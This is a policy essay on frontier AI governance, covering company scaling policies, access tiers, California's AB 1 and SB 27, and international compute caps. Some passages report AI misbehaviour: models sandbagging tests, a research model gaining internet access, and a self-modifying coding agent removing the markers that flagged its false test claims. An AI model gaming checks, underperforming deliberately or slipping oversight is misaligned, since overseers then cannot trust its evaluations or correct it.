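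Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its firm promise to pause unilaterally. One reason it gave was that its preset thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports with outside review. The old safety levels now appear in an appendix. A change made in April requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to approve the company's choice of reviewers. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, Anthropic's main response is now to publish a reasoned account of the risk, which outsiders can criticise but which doesn't commit the company to stopping.

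Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. Google then makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. This restricts release more firmly than Anthropic's reports do, but Google still decides whether a model has reached the level and whether the safety case is adequate.

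### Deciding who may use a model

A developer has many options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. It can give access to a few users first and admit more as evidence comes in. It can check who users are and what they want the model for. It can also require approval before its own staff use a model, and again before the public does.

Anthropic combined vetting with a general release on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. For example, a security firm testing a client's network may need help that would be just as useful to a criminal, and it can identify itself and ask for access.

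A test of underlying ability would put Fable and Mythos in the same tier. They differ in how much of that ability a given user can access, which the tier alone cannot control, so safeguards and vetting have to. Both measures depend on Anthropic keeping the weights to itself, and vetting an organisation reveals rather little about each of its employees.

OpenAI has added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases. It had just paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A review before staff use would come too late for a model that causes trouble during research, so OpenAI also cut live internet access from frontier training.

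These are all decisions by a developer about its own product. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public bodies decide who may use what. They propose three tiers:

- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for students, teachers and the public. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
- AI for Exploration is for researchers, developers and businesses that need more capable models. Registration, identity checks and monitoring would become stricter as the models improve, and the weights might be open or available only on application.
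- Full-Scale Frontier AI would go to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with a record of each use. Developers could not offer the weights for public download.

Four measures determine the tier, and the highest result wins:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, declared use)

Autonomy is rated from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 move a system toward the top tier even if its other abilities are moderate. Suppose a developer offers a model for classroom use, which corresponds to tier 1, but the model has tier 2 capability and can act for long periods with delegated authority. If its autonomy corresponds to tier 3, the model is placed in tier max(2, 3, 1, 1) = 3, even though it is offered for classroom use.

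Taking the maximum avoids the problem with Aguirre's count. The pathogen tool would move to a higher tier, however narrow it is, because biological design is a high-consequence domain. But one high score can mean that most users lose access to a useful model.

Toh and Jain let good safeguards loosen the conditions of access within a tier, but meeting a tier's safety requirements does not move a system out of it. A strict reading of their rules would therefore reserve any frontier model for vetted organisations, and the public would lose Fable along with Mythos. Anthropic's arrangement assumes that strong safeguards can justify opening a frontier model like Fable to nearly everyone. Which approach is better depends on how well the safeguards hold up when millions of people test them, which a tier based on ability does not measure.

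Toh and Jain want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, because developers' grades of their own systems are quick but unverified, and thresholds written into law are slow and coarse. They would model international standards on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Those rules are voluntary, but engineers mostly follow them because otherwise their equipment wouldn't work with everyone else's. A company that ignored an access tier would face no such problem, so a government would have to penalize it.

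### California's AB 1

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would turn much of this into law and strengthen SB 53, the state's current transparency law for frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face breach, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

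The bill uses training compute to decide who is covered. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the current threshold but would be above the new one. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which AB 1 defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can avoid its stricter rules.

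SB 53 addresses dangerous abilities in its definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft listed "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators folded them into that definition in 2025, as Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records. The law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

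AB 1 would also change how much harm has to be at stake. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that AB 1 would reduce the number of deaths or serious injuries to one. Plenty of ordinary products can injure one person, so that threshold would exclude few risks. The wording of the list of abilities would then matter much more than it does now, because the list would have to separate catastrophic risks from everyday ones.

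Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says they would have to address severe threats as well as assess them. Developers would also have to report critical incidents, including the loss-of-control cases that SB 53 may miss, to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Large developers would have to admit state-assigned evaluators. In an emergency, the California Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

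That last power goes further than any of the company frameworks because it would take the decision to stop away from the developer. It resembles the "kill switch" in a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom's administration has since recommended something similar, and the state's attorney general is sponsoring AB 1. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix some technical problems. The bill can't move forward until the legislature returns in January. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

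### What a test can miss

A model has to exist before anyone can test it, so someone could steal its weights before the results are in, or the model could do damage during the test, as happened at Hugging Face. Testing at intervals during training shortens the time a model goes untested, but an ability can still appear between tests.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, partly because they can miss rare successes. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in every 200 attempts. Testers who give it 100 attempts will see no success about 61% of the time (0.995^100). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^1000). This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easier with a break-in than with a biological design. Running many more attempts would help,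 but serious tests of dangerous abilities can be slow and expensive, and testers won't be able to make as many attempts as all the people who might misuse a popular model.

A capable model might also deliberately underperform on a test. In 2025, OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations for this behaviour, known as "sandbagging". If a model can recognise a test and has some reason to fail it, testers learn very little from a low score. Repeating the test would not help, because the model would fail each time.

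Even an accurate result goes out of date as developers adjust their models, connect them to new tools and let them use more computing power on each problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend attaching explicit conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They also argue that testing models in isolation cannot establish whether a company is safe, since some of the risk comes from its hardware, its security and how its managers make decisions. A model's place in a tier should therefore expire, but none of the four measures in MAIAM has an expiry date.

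A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and noted that it depends on a model "automating" attacks. An AI system might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them. The post also found it unclear how much assurance would be enough once a model had crossed the threshold. These are choices about how much risk to accept, and more testing cannot settle them. It matters a lot who makes them, because a company that finds its own model too dangerous to release may lose months of sales. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust firms that are "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries.

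A developer that has kept the weights private can still respond to a mistaken test result, for example by tightening the safeguards or cutting off a user. The same forum post was fairly unworried about misuse of hosted models for this reason, expecting small incidents to come to light before large ones. A developer that has published the weights cannot make these corrections. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200 of computing. A regulator therefore learns little from a test of the original model about the modified versions that people will run. The emergency orders in AB 1 would have the same weakness, since the state could order a company to stop distributing a file but could not retrieve the copies.

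A test meant to clear a model for open release has to cover more than a test for hosted release, and should measure what the model can do after someone has tried hard to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain include such a test in their assessment. They would give a system that fails it the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

Despite these faults, measured ability is a better indicator of danger than compute. Tests can identify a small model that learned its skills from a larger one, or a model that improved greatly through reinforcement learning, both of which a count of pretraining compute would miss. They can also clear a very large model that isn't good at anything harmful. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum tier, and rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models count as frontier systems.

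AB 1 uses compute as an initial filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, so its rules on ability apply only to models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below that threshold, and AB 1 would not require anyone to test them.

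## Proposed caps on the size of training runs

A bill like AB 1 lets a developer train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that apply to large models. Several draft international treaties go further and forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute, but no country has adopted one. The proposed limits range from 10^24 FLOP, which Meta exceeded with its 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, to 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when its author chose it. Much of this gap exists because some authors want to hold AI at or below its present level, while others mainly want to rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

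### Miotti's draft of 2023

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed two limits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would not restrict developers below 10^21 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to regulate developers, who would need to show that they had safeguards such as information security, outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, governments would prohibit both companies and their own armed forces from developing, transferring, possessing or using AI systems.

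University groups training fairly small language models would have to comply with the lower limit, because by the usual formula a model with one billion parameters passes 10^21 FLOP after about 170 billion tokens. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, even if they are trained with less compute than the cap allows, but the draft contains no test for deciding when a developer has built either.

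Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They would also negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust both numbers. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti expected the numbers to fall as methods improved.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, recommends the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". A multinational consortium would enforce it and do research on controlling powerful AI. If governments could not impose the cap at once, the paper recommends that they at least build the institutions needed to do so later.

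### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre put the limits above the frontier instead. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output of a model, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computing while it runs. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, starting with good-faith quarterly estimates. By his rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s is about a thousand H100 chips running a model, so the rate cap would allow about 100,000. A cluster running constantly at the rate cap would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

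The appendixes to Keep the Future Human describe how this might happen. The US government would ask companies that operate in the country or use American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up the agency that could move the limits.

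Aguirre doubts that caps this high would, on their own, prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on his tiers and liability rules for that, and wants the caps mainly to block a runaway to superintelligence. Developers may reach the caps fairly soon. If the largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP around the start of 2026 and keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10^27 around the middle of 2027.

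### A pause button without a fixed number

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button". Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Under their proposal, a national regulator or treaty body would give each chip an allowance of computation, and its owner would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Officials could renew licences automatically in ordinary times and refuse to renew them during a pause. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling cited in other proposals, but does not settle on a figure of its own.

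They give more thought to how the limit should change. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise it, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If a new model matched the best earlier score with a fifth of the compute, for example, the panel might cut the limit to a fifth of its previous level. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the trigger for a pause, because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of, but consider them good enough for adjusting a compute limit, given a large safety margin. However, the panel could lower the limit only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

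### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The two governments would form its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle the daily work. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

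- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must declare the run beforehand, submit the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Inspectors can ask for copies of the half-trained model and can pause the run. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
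- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model that existed before the agreement.

Under the formula, a developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens before monitoring began. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and need monitoring. Nobody could train another model like Meta's 70-billion-parameter one. The technical body would count operations both as performed and as their 16-bit equivalent, and use the higher total, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to lower-precision numbers. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, so the two caps of 10^24 are not quite the same size.

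MIRI's own texts differ on how much control the authorities have over training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run. In *Article IV*, part of a separate web version of the treaty, 30 days without a reply count as approval, although officials can extend the deadline. A comment in the paper by Scher and colleagues describes the rule as "reporting but not approval". If both governments must approve each run, either one could delay runs by the other's universities and start-ups for reasons unrelated to safety.

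The versions also differ on exemptions. Under *Article IV*, two thirds of the Executive Council can authorise exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception might allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or approve smaller runs by default. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exemptions and any council member can veto them. A two-thirds vote on a council of two needs both members, so the versions would differ in practice only after other countries joined.

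The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues value the need for consensus because it makes the limits hard to loosen, but it makes them equally hard to tighten. If methods improved, one government could still block a lower cap.

### Models that already exist

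Miotti's ban on possession and use would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which MIRI lists as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft lets people keep using every model trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues did not think anyone could stop people from using those copies, but thought an authority could prevent large modifications, so the draft limits post-training separately, to 10^23 FLOP. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, that is a quarter of one per cent of the original training compute, enough to train on about 41 billion more tokens. A company could still adapt the model to its own documents, but could not do a very large amount of reinforcement learning on it.

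Scher and colleagues would have left existing models in use because they judged that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that once AI could automate a large part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people run models, which would be much harder to check than training. Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI progress sped up mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, suggests that AI has reached that point or is close to it. An agreement on these terms that took effect in 2027 would ban the research but leave in use models that can do much of it.

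### Why the cap is below the frontier

The largest runs so far have probably used more than a hundred times as much compute as the MIRI cap allows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the cap with two open-weight models from 2025 that were near the frontier at the time. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. These two models make the cap look less drastic than the largest runs do, because they show that a careful developer could already train a very useful model with only a few times the compute it allows.

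The delay before the agreement takes effect closes most of the remaining gap. MIRI imagined it taking effect one to two years later, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, about the range of those two models. If progress is tenfold a year, the 2025 equivalent would be 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which is the 2025 frontier. MIRI thought the recent trend was much faster than threefold.

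The obvious objection to any particular cap is that nobody agrees on where the danger begins. MIRI concedes this but argues that ignorance is a reason for caution, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake even without knowing how far away it is. MIRI also points out that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving beginners substantial help with biological weapons.

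The argument is good, but it assumes that current methods could lead to superintelligence, and someone who doubts this will see only the drawbacks of stopping. MIRI also admits that its numbers are a gamble. It is betting that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would not see runs as small as 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that nobody could build it with that much computing power and methods developed illegally afterwards. A higher cap would be easier to police, because a run that needs 100,000 chips is more conspicuous than one that needs 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

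### The ban on research

A cap does not stop methods from improving. At threefold a year, a developer held to 10^24 FLOP could match a 10^26 run of today in a little over four years. Someone training below 10^22, with no monitoring at all, could do it in a little over eight. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research too. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
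- ways of spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would class each restricted topic as either prohibited or controlled, with controlled research allowed to continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general ability. People would keep disputing that boundary, because a better way to train a medical model may well work for any model.

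Scher and colleagues think the caps would fail without this ban. As steady progress reduced the compute needed for training, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, roughly two years of normal progress, and another invention like it could undermine the agreement with little warning. Someone might also find a wholly different approach to AI that needs far less compute, and a cap based on today's methods would miss it.

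The argument from steady progress is probably the weakest of these. If many efficiency gains appear only in large runs, as some research on algorithmic progress suggests, a cap would slow progress for everyone beneath it even without a research ban. But it would not protect against a sudden invention.

Many people will object that governments should not forbid ideas. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only as unavoidable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. They point to American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private person works it out. They also point to the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some of the more dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They acknowledge that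 these precedents show that governments and scientists can adopt such restrictions, but not that the restrictions would work for AI. A nuclear programme also needs scarce materials, whereas much AI research needs only a computer and public knowledge.

The number of people to watch depends on what the authorities are worried about. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials might interview them. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban would probably stop large, organised projects, because companies obey the law and need to publish, hire and raise money. It would be much less reliable against a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary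 hardware. Such groups are also the ones a compute cap is least able to stop, and Scher and colleagues admit that they would be hard to find.

Tracking researchers and training runs would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

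### Lost benefits

Every cap means giving up something useful, and the MIRI draft would require giving up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks including lost AI abilities, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They argue that people would keep today's models and could go on building specialised ones.

Aguirre goes further and thinks people "may lose surprisingly little". He points out that the protein model AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought existing language models could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can still enjoy the benefits of more powerful AI later, whereas they cannot undo a catastrophe.

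The strength of this argument depends on the length of the wait. Aguirre expects almost everyone to receive the benefits eventually, which is plausible for a delay of a few years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and many people who are ill now would die before it ended. They argue that because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are, the world should prepare for a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had been solving safety problems for years and agreed that their methods worked.

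### The United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the agreement starts with the two governments and then puts pressure on everyone else. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision but would deny them to countries outside the agreement. They would next impose sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. These threats might prevent a dangerous project, but acting on a mistaken suspicion could start a war.

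Scher and colleagues acknowledged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to these proposals. MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps. The two countries could promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, set up secure channels between officials, give notice of large training runs and jointly test inspection methods. These steps would be worth taking even if they never led to a cap, but they postpone the main difficulty of persuading two rivals to stop at the same time.

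### What happens when a cap ends

A cap restricts what companies do with their chips, but they could keep buying more and have far more compute when the cap ended than when it began. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model of a laboratory that passes a series of milestones. A pause in which nobody learns anything adds risk, because the laboratory holds a possibly dangerous AI model for longer. But if its stock of compute grows during the pause, it then passes the later milestones faster and spends less time exposed to the risks at each.

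In the paper's example, the two effects cancel out for a pause that begins 12.8 months in. A later pause raises the total risk and an earlier one lowers it, even though no safety research gets done. This result assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the rush after a pause could make things worse. The AI Futures Project has also warned that once an international agreement ended, compute that companies had left unused would drive very fast progress. The MIRI draft could partly address this problem because its council may limit how many AI chips factories make each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly.

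### A conditional alternative

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder treaty. A developer could train a model above a compute threshold if it accepted strict oversight, including audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The MIRI draft would instead ban large runs until governments decide that they are safe.

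A conditional treaty would mean giving up much less if the danger turned out to be small or far off, and governments would find it easier to sign. But it depends on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because such a limit can apply before a model is trained.

Other authors in the review would concentrate large runs in one place. Bilge would allow runs above 10^23 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory, and would forbid runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose a joint laboratory, but define their limits by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk rather than FLOP.

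| Proposal | Free of compute rules | Allowed with conditions | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Below 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, under national regulation | Above 10^24 FLOP, including possession and use |
| *Taking control* | Below a threshold still to be chosen | From that threshold to 10^24 FLOP, with evidence of safety | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Below 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s | From there up to the caps, with reporting | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s |
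| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Below a compute threshold | Above the threshold, with audits | Development that the safety institutes pause |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Depends on the licensing rules | Below the ceiling, with renewable chip licences | Above a ceiling still to be chosen; 10^25 FLOP is an example |
| Scher and colleagues | Below 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training existing models |

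## Proposed limits on AI that improves AI

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs and ban much of the research into better training methods. The American bills of 2026 are narrower and aim mainly at research that AI does itself. Their supporters fear that a company whose models design better models could soon develop AI faster than anyone can follow. To write such a rule, legislators have to define "AI improving AI", a phrase people use for several different things.

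### What a system can change

The most literal kind of self-modification is a system changing its own weights or code. A developer could let a model change its weights by continuing to train on its own work. Code is easier to change than weights. An AI agent is a model running inside ordinary software that gives it tools, stores its notes and restarts it after a failure, and an agent that can program can rewrite that software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a coding agent do this repeatedly and built on the versions that worked. The share of problems the agent solved in a standard software test rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model inside it stayed the same.

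A system might instead change its goals, or the controls that let people correct it or shut it down, which could do harm even if the system became no more capable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a small example when they tried to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests that it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to catch false claims. Aguirre's RT-3 tier addresses this danger by requiring a kill switch that nobody can remove.

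AI can also do a company's AI research without modifying itself. For example, Claude might write the code that trains the next Claude. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as the endpoint of this process. A law that only forbade systems to alter their own weights would not cover such research. The bills mainly target this third kind of change, and companies have begun to publish figures on how far it has gone.

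### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI instead estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), in October they completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

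The two figures are not comparable, because OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that its staff chose to hand over, while Anthropic's is closer to a share of all the work. OpenAI's figure could rise because staff got better at choosing tasks, or fall because they handed over more ambitious ones.

Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This simplifies things, because experiments also need computing power, and AI can do useful work that people would not have had time for. But it shows why a modest speed-up today could be followed by a very large one, and why so much of the argument is about *full* automation.

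### Testing the definitions on ordinary work

Two 2026 reports in the San Francisco Focal differ on what the California bills target. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* describes AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* describes a process in which AI models build future AI models, whether or not people take part.

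SB 27, a California bill that would slow AI research, would forbid particular uses of a new frontier model during a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research or use its output to "materially improve" the design or training of frontier models.

These wordings give different answers for quite routine work. The table applies each one literally.

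| Activity | AI improves itself without people | AI models build future models | Forbidden during SB 27's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple program tries hundreds of training settings and keeps the best | No, since the program itself stays the same | Only if the program counts as an AI model | No, unless a new frontier model runs the search |
| A coding assistant completes an engineer's training code | No | Arguably | Yes, if the assistant is a new frontier model and the improvement is material |
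| A model writes and grades training examples for its successor | No, if people run the process | Yes | Probably, if the model is new |
| An agent rewrites its own instructions while working for a customer | Yes | No | No |
| Agents choose, run and interpret training experiments unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they run on a new frontier model |

Only the last case is clearly what worries people. The broad wording also covers coding assistants and machine-written training examples, which developers routinely use. The narrow wording would exclude a laboratory in which AI does 99% of the research and one employee approves each step, even though that laboratory could be moving nearly as fast as a fully automated one.

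SB 27 avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't need a general definition of self-improvement, but the word "materially" and the list of permitted uses both leave much open to dispute. During the wait, a company may train the model, test it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. If those are the only permitted uses, an engineer could not ask the new model for help with billing software, which has nothing to do with AI research. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but somewhat vague, and that it may need more detail before anyone can enforce it.

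The waiting period restarts whenever the model's weights change. A company that adjusts a model every week would therefore have to keep an unchanged copy for research. A model that kept changing its own weights would never complete the waiting period, so the rule would effectively bar it from AI research.

### Bans

Stan reports that Khanna's planned federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Mowshowitz describes California's SB 11 as an outright moratorium. SB 11 appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to pause the development of recursive self-improvement, a moratorium that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls temporary. Another of McNerney's bills would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

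The conditions for ending such a ban matter almost as much as what it forbids. Khanna's plan would keep the ban in place until the government had built the safeguards, so a slow or underfunded agency would prolong it. A moratorium with a fixed end date would expire even if nobody had made self-improving AI any safer.

With a ban, nobody has to choose a percentage or measure how a company divides its computing power, and the ban can cover a dangerous method however little compute it uses. But a ban needs a clear definition of what it prohibits, especially if people can go to prison for breaking it. An employee has to be able to tell whether asking a model to speed up training code is ordinary programming or a crime.

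A ban with no size threshold might also cover experiments like the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a student repeating them at home. Adding a threshold would make the ban depend on a compute limit that weakens as methods improve. According to Newsweek, a recent Microsoft white paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, along with legal limits on the most dangerous abilities.

### SB 27

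State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. Becker told reporters that the "race dynamic" was driving acceleration that safety checks could not keep up with. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument at Becker's press conference. In White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Adler says companies know of basic safety practices but largely don't follow them because none is willing to fall behind. If he is right, a limit that binds all the leading companies at once could let each follow safety practices it would not risk following alone.

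The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that meets two tests. It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and in the past 12 months it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, counting both computing and staff pay. Private individuals, universities and most start-ups would be exempt. These companies would face two limits from 1 April 2027:

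- **A research compute cap.** Only a fixed percentage of a company's compute could go to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** After the last change to the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to wait a fixed time before using that model for frontier AI research.

The companies would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much their staff think AI speeds up their work.

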